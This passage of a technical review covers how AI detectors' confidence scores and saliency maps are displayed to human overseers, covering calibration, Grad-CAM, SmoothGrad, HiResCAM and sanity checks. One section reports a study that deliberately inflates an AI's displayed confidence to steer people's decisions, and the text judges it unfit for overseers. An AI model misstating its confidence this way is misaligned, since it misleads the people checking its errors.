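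Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found that a graded alarm can worsen performance. Graduate students at Tsinghua University searched X-ray images of bags for weapons, with either a two-level alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") or a four-level one that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". Their performance did not differ significantly between the two alarms when the simulated detector was right 70% or 80% of the time. At 90%, their average d', a measure of how well they distinguished bags with weapons from bags without, was 1.87 with four levels and roughly 2.8 with two, compared with 2.56 for the detector alone.

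The extra labels may have unsettled people who would otherwise have followed a good detector, although an ideal user could ignore them. But only six students worked at each level of reliability, and Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed 18, yet explains only one of the three exclusions. The effect needs to be tested on more people before anyone designs an alarm around it.

### What the percentage refers to

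A percentage is useful only if the overseer knows what it measures. A detector might label a 50-sentence essay "60% AI". If 60% is the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the evidence is weak, because people wrote four in ten of the essays that a calibrated detector gives this score. An instructor should do little in response. If 60% is the share of sentences classified as machine-written, the detector flagged 30 sentences, and its confidence in each may be close to 100%. The instructor should then probably ask the student about those sentences.

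Turnitin's percentage is a share of the text. *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores* (Adam, undated), a page from the rival company GPTZero, describes a display that separates share from probability. It shows the probabilities that a document is AI-written, human-written or a mixture, and highlights the sentences that are likely to be AI-generated. It also gives a confidence label of "low", "medium" or "high". One example document gets 79% for "mixed", which is the probability that the text is a mixture. A hurried reader could still take it to mean that a machine wrote 79% of the text.

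### What calibration does and does not guarantee

A confidence score should also match reality, which is called calibration, but a calibrated score can still be useless. If 300 of 1,000 pictures are fake, a detector that gives every picture a 30% chance of being fake is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell the fake pictures from the real ones. Suppose a second detector gives 250 of the pictures a 90% chance of being fake and the other 750 a 10% chance. If 225 of the first group and 75 of the second are fake, this detector is also perfectly calibrated, and its scores are useful because they show which pictures are more likely to be fake.

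A third detector sorts the pictures the same way but displays 99% and 1%. It has the same d' as the second, so an overseer who knew how far off the percentages were could correct them and lose no information. An overseer who believed them would expect about 2 or 3 genuine pictures among the 250 marked "99%", but there are 25. Researchers often summarise this mismatch with the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency, which here is 9 percentage points, or 0.09.

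Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose a company tests its detector on essays of which half are AI-written, and finds that 80% of those scored "80%" are AI-written. A score of 80% therefore multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 4. In a school where only 5% of essays are AI-written, the same score means odds of 4 to 19, or a 17% chance. The company can truthfully say its detector was calibrated on the test essays, but the score shown to instructors at this school is much too high.

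People seldom notice when a confidence score is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The confidence displayed with the advice averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points in the 70% group, where the scores were accurate. It rose by only 7.2 points in the 80% group, because they accepted more wrong advice, and by 6.5 points in the 60% group, because they rejected more good advice. Only about a quarter of the people shown inflated scores recognised that the scores were too high.

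In a second experiment, another 126 people were told whether the confidence was too high or too low and got feedback on each answer. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. But they also trusted the advice less, though it was as accurate as before, and their final results did not improve significantly. Warning people that a score is badly calibrated may therefore be a poor substitute for fixing it.

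### When a calibrated number is not enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible person can be unable to reach the best decisions even when the confidence score is perfectly calibrated. This can happen because calibration holds on average over all items, while the overseer also has an opinion about each one.

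In a hypothetical example, a program displays either a 60% or a 40% chance of disease for each of 800 X-rays. A doctor has already looked at each X-ray and feels either confident or doubtful that the disease is present. The table cells show how many patients have the disease.

| Program displays | Doctor doubtful | Doctor confident |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 of 300 (40%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| 40% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

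The program is perfectly calibrated, since 360 of the 600 patients it scores at 60% have the disease, as do 80 of the 200 it scores at 40%. The doctor's confidence is also informative. But when the doctor's confidence and the program's score are both low, 60% of patients have the disease, perhaps because one kind of real lesion looks faint, which lowers both.

The best policy, which no doctor would guess, is to say yes when the program and the doctor's own judgement are both positive and also when both are doubtful. It gets 560 patients right. A sensible doctor never switches from yes to no because the program or their own judgement has become more confident, and the best policy that follows this rule gets 540 right.

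Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. It holds when higher confidence from either the doctor or the program never means a lower chance of the target. One way to achieve it is to calibrate the program separately for each level of the doctor's confidence. A doubtful doctor would then see 40% on the films now marked "60%", and 60% on those now marked "40%". The drawback is that the system must record the doctor's opinion before it displays anything.

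Their evidence from real decisions was indirect. They reanalysed data from 471 Americans on four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or dating a painting. People with the AI's help outperformed the AI alone only on the task with the best alignment. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, and the paper advises caution about its conclusions.

Two years later, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested this directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). They recruited 703 people for a game in which players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. Players then saw a calibrated AI confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards each group saw. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess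 more often, by at least 15 percentage points.

That figure overstates what a display could do, because the groups differed in the evidence they saw as well as in alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner estimate. Its cards followed the same bias as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers recalibrated the displayed number to fit the players' own confidence. This improved the rate of best guesses by about 2 points, though the evidence for an improvement was strong only among players who had started with the right guess. The recalibration removed just under half of the maximum alignment error, so a more thorough version might do better.

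### Deliberate overconfidence

If people give a good detector too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might lead them to weigh it more appropriately. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They collected thousands of decisions and trained a model to predict how people respond to advice. They then searched for the distortion of the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers most accurate.

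The distortion can stretch the logarithm of the odds, add a constant to it, or do both, but it never changes which answer the advice favours. Adding 1, for example, multiplies the odds by 2.7, which turns 60% into 80% and 90% into 96%. The fitted version had a large constant, so even low-confidence advice appeared fairly confident.

Tests on new participants covered four tasks, with 50 people per task split between honest and exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all of the tasks, and it helped more where the advice was more accurate. British participants did two of the tasks, and their final accuracy with exaggerated advice was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs of cities than with honest advice.

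The "AI" in these experiments was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time or more, while people working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time. Exaggerating the AI's confidence helps because of this gap, since moving people towards the advice usually moves them towards the right answer. Li and colleagues found the opposite with advice that was right only 70% of the time, and simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues also show the benefit shrinking as the advice gets worse. Participants got no feedback, so they could not discover that the numbers were inflated.

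Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use. The method seems a bad idea even in principle for an overseer whose job is to catch the detector's mistakes, because it makes those mistakes look more certain too.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A displayed score can change the overseer's own confidence, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports experiments in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the numerical confidence that the AI displayed. An overseer whose doubts fade when the screen shows 95% is less able to judge independently whether the detector is right.

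*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The AI's certainty explained about 12% of the relevant variance (partial η² = .12), compared with only 3% for whether its advice was correct. The difference in confidence was small, at 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and some of it may arise because the AI is less certain about items that people also find hard.

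Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether showing an AI's confidence helps people judge when to follow its advice. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), seeing the AI's confidence made people follow less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice, and their performance did not improve. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels became significantly better at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, while detailed reasoning produced no such improvement.

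Verbal hedging can make advice sound less confident without detectably changing people's decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 experiment on advice about board-game moves, compared hedged advice with a condition in which the board was visible. People judged the hedged advice 24.9 points less confident (95% interval 18.9 to 30.7), but the two groups did not differ measurably in how often they accepted wrong moves or in how well they told good advice from bad. A designer who asks users only how confident a message sounds could mistake a change in tone for better oversight.

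## Turning attribution values into a saliency map

A saliency map can start from a gradient, which for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 positive and negative numbers, one for each pixel in each of the three colour channels. Software has to turn these numbers into a picture, and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that how it does so can strongly affect the impression the picture gives.

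*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical procedure. The software takes the absolute values of the attributions, sums them across the colour channels, caps the largest totals at the 99th percentile and scales the result to between 0 and 1. Some programs also smooth or enlarge the map. The software then converts the values to colours and usually lays them over the image.

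### Positive and negative values

Suppose four regions of an X-ray, A to D, have attribution values of +0.80, −0.80, +0.10 and 0 for pneumothorax. Each value is the region's contribution to the detector's raw score, which the detector then converts to a probability. If the raw score is the natural logarithm of the odds, region A multiplies the detector's estimated odds of pneumothorax by about 2.2 and region B divides them by the same amount.

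The absolute values are 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 and 0. Dividing by the largest gives 1, 1, 0.125 and 0, so the strongest evidence for a pneumothorax and the strongest evidence against it look identical. Other rules lose different information.

| Display rule | A (+0.80) | B (−0.80) | C (+0.10) | D (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value, divided by the maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Negative values set to 0, divided by the maximum | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
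| Signed values stretched to fit 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Signed values, with a neutral colour for 0 | +1 | −1 | +0.125 | 0 |

Setting negative values to 0 makes B look irrelevant. Stretching the signed values keeps their order but gives region D, which had no effect, a medium brightness. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, point out that this makes pixels with no effect look important. The last rule, a diverging colour scale such as blue to grey to red, keeps the sign and shows zero as grey, the neutral colour a viewer would expect.

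One reason to drop the sign of a gradient is that it shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, not whether the pixel is evidence for or against a detection. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a ball detector would have positive gradients for a white ball on a dark background and negative ones for a dark ball on a bright background, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. In the usual test set of handwritten digits, the digits are always white on black, so positive gradients do indicate evidence for the digit.

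Llorente and colleagues argue that the sign is worth keeping for photographs too. They made separate maps of the positive and negative gradients, then blackened pixels in order of importance on each map and measured how often the network's answer stayed the same. With a better map, the answer should change after fewer pixels are blackened, which gives a smaller area under the curve. For one network trained on small photographs, the area was 0.23 with the ordinary map and 0.11 with the positive one. For the most accurate network they tested, the areas were 0.49 and 0.37.

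The test favours the positive map, because blackening a pixel with a positive gradient should lower the score. The ordinary map also includes pixels where darkening should raise the score. Still, the results suggest that the sign contains useful information about the model, at least for someone who knows what the sign means.

### Colour channels

The next step reduces three numbers per pixel to one, by the formula

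m = |g_red| + |g_green| + |g_blue|.

Adding the values for the three colour channels gives one map instead of three, but the total doesn't show which colour mattered. The choice of formula can also change which pixels look most important. With a sum, a pixel with gradients of 0.3 in all three channels gets 0.9, while one with 0.8 in red and 0 elsewhere gets 0.8. The original saliency map method took the largest of the three values instead, which would give these pixels 0.3 and 0.8 and reverse their order. Llorente and colleagues say that almost all later papers follow the original convention, though the SmoothGrad recipe adds the channels. For a greyscale X-ray with a single channel, the two rules give the same result.

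### Capping and scaling

A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest. If the software simply divided by the largest value, most of the picture could turn out black. It therefore replaces any value above a cap P, usually the 99th percentile, with P itself and then divides by P:

displayed value = min(m, P) ÷ P.

In a 224 × 224 image, about 500 pixels will then have full brightness, however much their values differ. The table shows what scaling and capping do to three X-rays. The last column uses the same cap, 0.80, for all three.

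| X-ray | Attribution values | Divided by own maximum | Capped at 0.80, then divided by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effects | +0.80, −0.80, +0.10, 0 | 1, 1, 0.125, 0 | 1, 1, 0.125, 0 |
| Weak effects | +0.008, −0.008, +0.001, 0 | 1, 1, 0.125, 0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.001, 0 |
| One dominant value | +80, −0.80, +0.10, 0 | 1, 0.01, 0.001, 0 | 1, 1, 0.125, 0 |

When the software divides each map by its own maximum, the weak X-ray looks the same as the strong one, even though region A more than doubles the odds of a pneumothorax in the strong X-ray and raises them by less than 1% in the weak one. Capping makes the fainter regions of the third X-ray easier to see, but it hides that A's value is 100 times B's.

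*Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) uses a harsher rule, which sets values below the 80th percentile to the bottom of the scale and values above the 99th to the top. This makes the picture tidier, but about a fifth of the image will normally be highlighted whether the model relied on 2% of it or 60%. The size of the highlighted area therefore doesn't show how much of the image the model relied on.

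Some researchers use one scale for a whole set of images. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends this because scaling each map separately gives every map's maximum the same shade, even when the maxima differ drastically. It sets the top of the scale at the 99th percentile of all the values in the set, which is less sensitive to outliers than the overall maximum. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) sets both ends of the scale at percentiles of all the values in the set. If the lower percentile is a and the upper is b, a value u becomes 0 below a, 1 above b, and (u − a) ÷ (b − a) in between.

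A shared scale preserves differences in strength between images, but it can make the pattern within a weak image invisible. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, regions A and B of the weak X-ray would get level 3, and C would round to 0. The scale also depends on the images in the reference set, so a hospital that changed its scanner or its model would have to compute a new scale.

An easier solution is to scale each map separately and print its maximum beside the colour bar. Dividing a map by its maximum loses no information if the viewer knows the maximum. An overseer could tell the strong X-ray from the weak one by the labels "maximum 0.80" and "maximum 0.008", but would need some experience with the detector to know which values are large.

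### Smoothing

Raw gradient maps often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. To illustrate this, they gradually changed a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradients at the pixel they examined changed significantly.

Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to n copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

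smoothed map = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)].

Here x is the image and M(x) is its gradient map. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps the influence of pixels in training images, uses similar settings, with 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

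SmoothGrad's average describes a neighbourhood of similar images instead of the image on the screen, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes its values as slightly less precise local attributions than the plain gradient. If a pixel's gradient is +0.6 in half the noisy copies and −0.6 in the other half, the average is 0, and the pixel looks like one that never affects the score. The pixel would have received 0.6 if the software had taken absolute values before averaging.

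Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they had no correct maps for comparison, and they accept that scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision. If so, smoothing would remove accurate information because it looks like noise.

### Grad-CAM's coarse grid

Grad-CAM avoids most of the speckle by working with a coarse grid inside the network instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the filter responded strongly.

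Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. For each feature map Aₖ, it computes the gradient of the raw score y at every grid position and averages these gradients to get one weight:

αₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with 0:

L(i, j) = max[0, α₁A₁(i, j) + α₂A₂(i, j) + …].

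Selvaraju and colleagues removed the negative values to show only what supports the chosen answer. Without this step, their maps sometimes highlighted other things and located objects less accurately. But removing the negative values makes evidence against the answer look the same as no evidence. To show the regions that count against the answer, they reverse the sign of the gradients and draw a second map.

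The networks in the original paper had a 14 × 14 grid. If a network's last grid is 7 × 7 and the image is 224 × 224 pixels, each value covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Software usually produces the 50,176 pixels from these 49 values by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with a gradual slope. Between the centre of a block with a value of 1 and the centre of a neighbour with a value of 0, a pixel a quarter of the way across gets 0.75 and one halfway gets 0.5. The smooth edge of the coloured patch therefore comes from the interpolation. If the X-ray covers 35 cm, each block is 5 cm wide, so the map cannot show where within the block a 1 cm nodule lies.

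Whether the map uses gradients of the raw score or of the probability also matters. If the raw score is the log odds and p is the probability computed from it, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. That factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so for the same raw-score gradient, a map made from the probability is about 25 times fainter at 0.99. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM produced nearly dark maps when a network's output was close to 1, and that such low values can make scaling numerically unstable. On a shared scale, the detector's most confident findings could therefore look weak. Taking gradients of the raw score, as the original method does, avoids this problem.

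Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with maps made by covering parts of the image, using 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.254, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for three other methods. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than existing methods, but its correlation is still low.

Even a coarse map can still reveal a serious fault. The same researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. To notice this fault, the overseer only needed to know that the network was relying on the head. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

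### Highlights in places the model did not use

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified a fault in Grad-CAM that arises when the method averages the gradients. Changing the colours or scale cannot fix it.

Grad-CAM's brightest spot can be a position that contributed nothing to the score. Suppose a network has one feature map with two positions, where the values are 1 and 3. The final layer multiplies them by weights of 2 and 0 and adds the results, so the raw score is 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, all of it from the first position. The gradients equal the weights, and Grad-CAM averages them to get 1. Its map is 1 × (1, 3), which becomes (0.33, 1) after scaling, so the second position is the brightest.

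HiResCAM, the alternative Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each value by its own gradient. In this example it gives (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling, which correctly shows where the score came from.

They prove that HiResCAM highlights only positions that raise the score, provided that it uses the last convolutional layer and the network ends in a single fully connected layer, like the one in this example. Those positions are still blocks on a coarse grid. But many common networks, including ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, average each feature map before the final layer. Every position in a feature map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps. For networks with several fully connected layers, neither method has the guarantee. An overseer would therefore need to know the network's design to tell whether the objection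 applies, and manufacturers such as hChestXR's do not disclose it.

In tests on photographs, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would produce different maps. HiResCAM had zero error on every type of object, but only because its map is provably the correct answer for these networks. Their survey of 42 online workers is more informative. The workers compared both maps for 250 image-object pairs, without knowing which method had made each map. For most types of object, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object.

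If the network relied on the tracks, the less accurate map may therefore look better to a viewer who expects to see the train highlighted. For this reason, Draelos and Carin argue against judging an explanation by how well it overlaps the object.

They also show CT scans in which Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall. HiResCAM indicated that the same network had used the lungs. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a valid detection. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

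### Colours and the overlay

A colour map assigns a colour to each value between 0 and 1 to make differences visible. The viewer can no longer read off exact values, and has to know the convention to interpret the colours. In one figure in the original Grad-CAM paper, red marks evidence for an answer in some panels and blue marks it in others. The caption explains this, but overseers may not have a caption.

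The software then often lays the colours over the original image. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) describes these translucent heatmaps as a way to highlight the regions that contribute to a classification. If a is the opacity of the overlay, then

displayed pixel = (1 − a) × image pixel + a × heatmap colour.

Laying a semi-transparent map over the X-ray lets the viewer see which part of the image each colour refers to, but it obscures both layers. With an opacity of 0.4, two neighbouring greys that differ by 0.10 in the X-ray differ by only 0.06 under an even patch of colour, so a faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung becomes harder to see in the area the map highlights. The map's colours also change with the grey beneath them. Pure red has a red value of 1, but the displayed value is 0.46 over a dark grey of 0.1 and 0.94 over a light grey of 0.9. A button that hides the overlay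 would let the overseer see the original X-ray, and a separate copy of the map would show the colours unmixed.

### Multiplying by the input

Some methods multiply the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's brightness and display the product. The best argument for this comes from linear models. If a model's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the gradient at pixel i is its weight wᵢ, but the pixel contributes wᵢxᵢ to the score. A pixel with a weight of 0.5 and a brightness of 0.8 adds 0.4. If its brightness were 0, it would add nothing, however large its weight.

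Integrated gradients, a widely used method, extends the idea to networks that are not linear. It starts from a baseline image, typically black, and brightens it step by step into the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The results add up to the difference between the two images' scores. Scaling a map for display hides this property. The strong X-ray's values in the earlier example add up to +0.10, but the displayed values add up to a meaningless 2.125.

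Multiplying gradients by pixel values copies the image into the map. Suppose the gradients are 0.5 everywhere, and the brightness jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at the edge of a rib. The products are 0.05 and 0.45, so the map shows a sharp rib edge even though the gradients have none. Smilkov and colleagues warn that it can be unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the original image. They add that if black pixels have the value 0, a map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

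Chest X-rays could have the same problem, because the trapped air of a pneumothorax looks dark. Multiplying by brightness would dim the map in the area a doctor wants to see. If the software stored the X-ray as a negative, that area would be bright and the multiplication would emphasise it.

Singla and colleagues oppose multiplying by the input, which they say artificially enhances the picture. When they removed the multiplication, they observed numerous failures in existing methods. Their objection is strong when viewers take the map to show where the model is sensitive, but weaker when they want to know how much each pixel contributed compared with a black one. In that case, the display should label black as the baseline.

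HiResCAM also multiplies gradients by values, but it uses the network's internal feature maps instead of the pixels. In the networks covered by its proof, everything after those feature maps is linear, so the argument from linear models applies exactly.

### Testing maps with random weights

A saliency map may look wrong because the attribution method is bad or because good values are displayed badly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests that help distinguish these causes.

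One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its behaviour should change. The other test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images. If its map looks like the map for a properly trained network, the map does not show how images relate to their true labels.

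The tests covered a large photograph classifier and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their values changed when the weights became random. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its values hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. A better display would not have helped these two methods, since their values barely depended on the learned weights.

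With integrated gradients and gradient multiplied by input, the outline of a bird remained visible in the absolute-value display after the researchers had randomised many layers of the network. Numerical comparisons of the absolute values also showed a strong similarity to the original map. But when the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, so the absolute-value display had hidden a change in the attribution values.

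This distinction came partly out of a dispute. In an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and three colleagues had reported that random and trained networks produce visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied, in a note on that paper, that the similarity arose because the analysis ignored the signs of the attribution values and, for integrated gradients, included pixels that match the baseline, which get 0 from any network. After correcting for both, they found no correlation between the trained and random networks' values. They also noted that researchers knew too little about how viewers interpret the difference.

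Even an untrained network can produce a convincing saliency map, because convolutional filters respond differently at edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same gradient, but at an edge the pattern of active filter positions changes, and so does the gradient, so the map outlines the objects. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

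The results cast doubt on an experiment in the original Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 54 online workers to compare two networks, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16, using maps for images that both had classified correctly. With Guided Grad-CAM maps, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to +2. But if these maps barely depend on what a network has learned, the workers may have preferred VGG-16 because of how its maps looked, and that look could come from its different architecture.

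*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weight test depend on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. The maps from plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and looked different from a random network's maps, so both methods passed. When a picture contains only one object, a method that outlines whatever is there may look insensitive to the model.

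*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises the opposite concern, that a poor map can easily pass the random-weight test. Maps made of random noise scored well because they changed completely each time, though they explained nothing. The paper also argues that the test may reward a map for changing even when the new weights barely affect the model's output and a faithful map should therefore change little. It found that the test ranked methods quite differently from rankings based on covering parts of the image. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a map is faithful, while failing it is a stronger warning, especially if the method also fails on images with several objects.

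## How people read heatmaps on images and text

People can misread a saliency map even when its values are accurate. The same value can seem more or less important depending on whether it appears as an outline or a colour, how long the coloured word is, or how dark the next word is. Most experiments on this asked people what a map seemed to show, so they give little evidence about whether anyone made better decisions with it.

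### Masks, contours and heatmaps

In a photograph of a dog, the attribution values might be 0.9 on the head, 0.6 on the legs and 0.4 on the surrounding grass. A binary mask shows only the areas above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the head and legs look equally important and the grass disappears. At 0.3, all three look equally important. A contour plot draws lines through points of equal value, like the height lines on a hiking map, and a heatmap gives each value its own colour. Both can show that the head matters more than the grass.

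In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested how these formats affect how people judge a map. They recruited 90 people (41 college students and 49 people from the online platform Prolific) and showed each person only one format. The maps came from Grad-CAM and ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with one object outlined, and nine versions of the same map with different cut-offs. Their task was to select every version that covered most of the object, stayed mostly within it and included its most characteristic parts.

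The cut-offs significantly affected which versions people accepted, so whether a map seemed to fit the object depended partly on a setting unrelated to the model. People also accepted more of the nine versions when the map spread well beyond the object (3.6 on average) than when it covered only a small part of it (2.4).

Automatic scores can miss this difference. Intersection over union, a common score, divides the area shared by the map and the object by the total area they cover together. Suppose a dog covers 100 squares of a picture. A map that covers the whole dog and 300 squares of grass scores 100 ÷ 400, or 0.25. A map that covers only 25 squares of the dog and no grass scores 25 ÷ 100, also 0.25. People would probably prefer the map that includes the grass, even though it might come from a network that relies mainly on grass.

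The format made little difference when the overlap was poor, but it mattered more as the overlap improved. For each 0.1 rise in overlap, measured as intersection over union, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. In one example, a participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, while another accepted three masks made from the same values. The masks cut the bear into two pieces, while the heatmaps showed a darker area joining them.

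Zhao and colleagues conclude that people use the extra detail in contours and heatmaps. The comparison between contours and masks supports this, because both had cut-offs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The comparison between heatmaps and masks is less fair. Each heatmap had a lower and an upper limit, and if all possible pairs were equally likely, the lower limit averaged about 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the masks' cut-offs. The heatmaps therefore tended to show more of the saliency map, which alone could have made them easier to accept.

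Acceptance rose with overlap, and the rise did not differ significantly between contours and heatmaps, though people found contours more mentally demanding. The effect of the format did not depend on the object's shape. But people accepted more versions when the object had a complicated outline, perhaps because it is harder to see where such an outline and a soft-edged map differ.

The experiment measured whether people thought a map fit an object, not whether they understood the model or made better decisions. The researchers also built a tool that predicts which settings viewers will accept. The tool could help designers avoid confusing displays, but a vendor could just as easily use it to make a poor map look convincing.

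### Blurred and rainbow maps

Many heatmaps use a rainbow colour scale called "jet", which runs from blue for low values through green to red for high ones. *CMasher* (2020), which presents a set of colour scales for scientific plots, calls jet a poor way to represent numbers. Equal steps in value should look like equal steps in colour, but jet's colours change unevenly, so a small difference in value can look like a sharp boundary. People who still use jet often argue that its wide range of colours makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart.

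When a semi-transparent heatmap covers a colour photograph, the colours mix, and jet also makes the result more confusing. A red barn under the blue that marks an unimportant area looks purple, and a viewer who hasn't seen the original photograph can't tell how much of that colour comes from the map.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) lists this mixing as one of two disadvantages of jet overlays. The other is that unimportant regions remain visible and can attract attention involuntarily. For example, a bright face in the corner of a photograph can still draw the eye under a blue tint. The paper's alternative keeps the important parts of the photograph sharp and blurs the rest.

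Researchers compared two heatmap formats, blurred maps and jet maps, with 631 online participants, who predicted which of two labels a version of ResNet-50 would give to each of 150 photographs. About a third saw blurred maps, a third saw jet maps and a third saw no maps. When the AI was wrong, either format raised the odds of a correct prediction by about 54%. When the AI was right, blurred maps lowered the odds by about 39% and jet maps by about 46%. The researchers found no significant difference between the two formats.

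These results neither confirm nor refute the worries about jet. Participants predicted the AI's answers, and the experiment did not directly test which regions seemed important to them or what drew their attention.

The blurred maps also contained less information, which could have cancelled out any advantage. To blur a pixel, the software averaged it with its neighbours over a square whose width depended on the pixel's attribution value z:

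width in pixels = 30 ÷ (1 + e^(20z − 10)), rounded up.

The blur width is 30 pixels at values of 0 and 0.3, 15 pixels at 0.5, and a single pixel, which means no blur, at 0.7 and above. A blurred map is therefore close to a binary mask with soft edges. Participants predicted the AI's answers about as well with it as with the jet colormap, which shows finer distinctions, so the task may have required only a rough idea of which areas the network used.

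Blurring has a more serious drawback for an overseer who also has to find what the detector missed. A small tumour in an area the detector ignored would be visible under a blue tint but might disappear in the blur.

### Coloured words

Software can colour words the way it colours pixels, with a deeper shade for words that had more influence on the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read these shades. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words in different shades of red. The shades supposedly explained how a model had judged each sentence's sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

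In fact, the researchers had chosen the shades at random. This let them check whether participants rated the same shade differently in different contexts. It also means the study measured only perceived importance, since there was no real decision for participants to get right.

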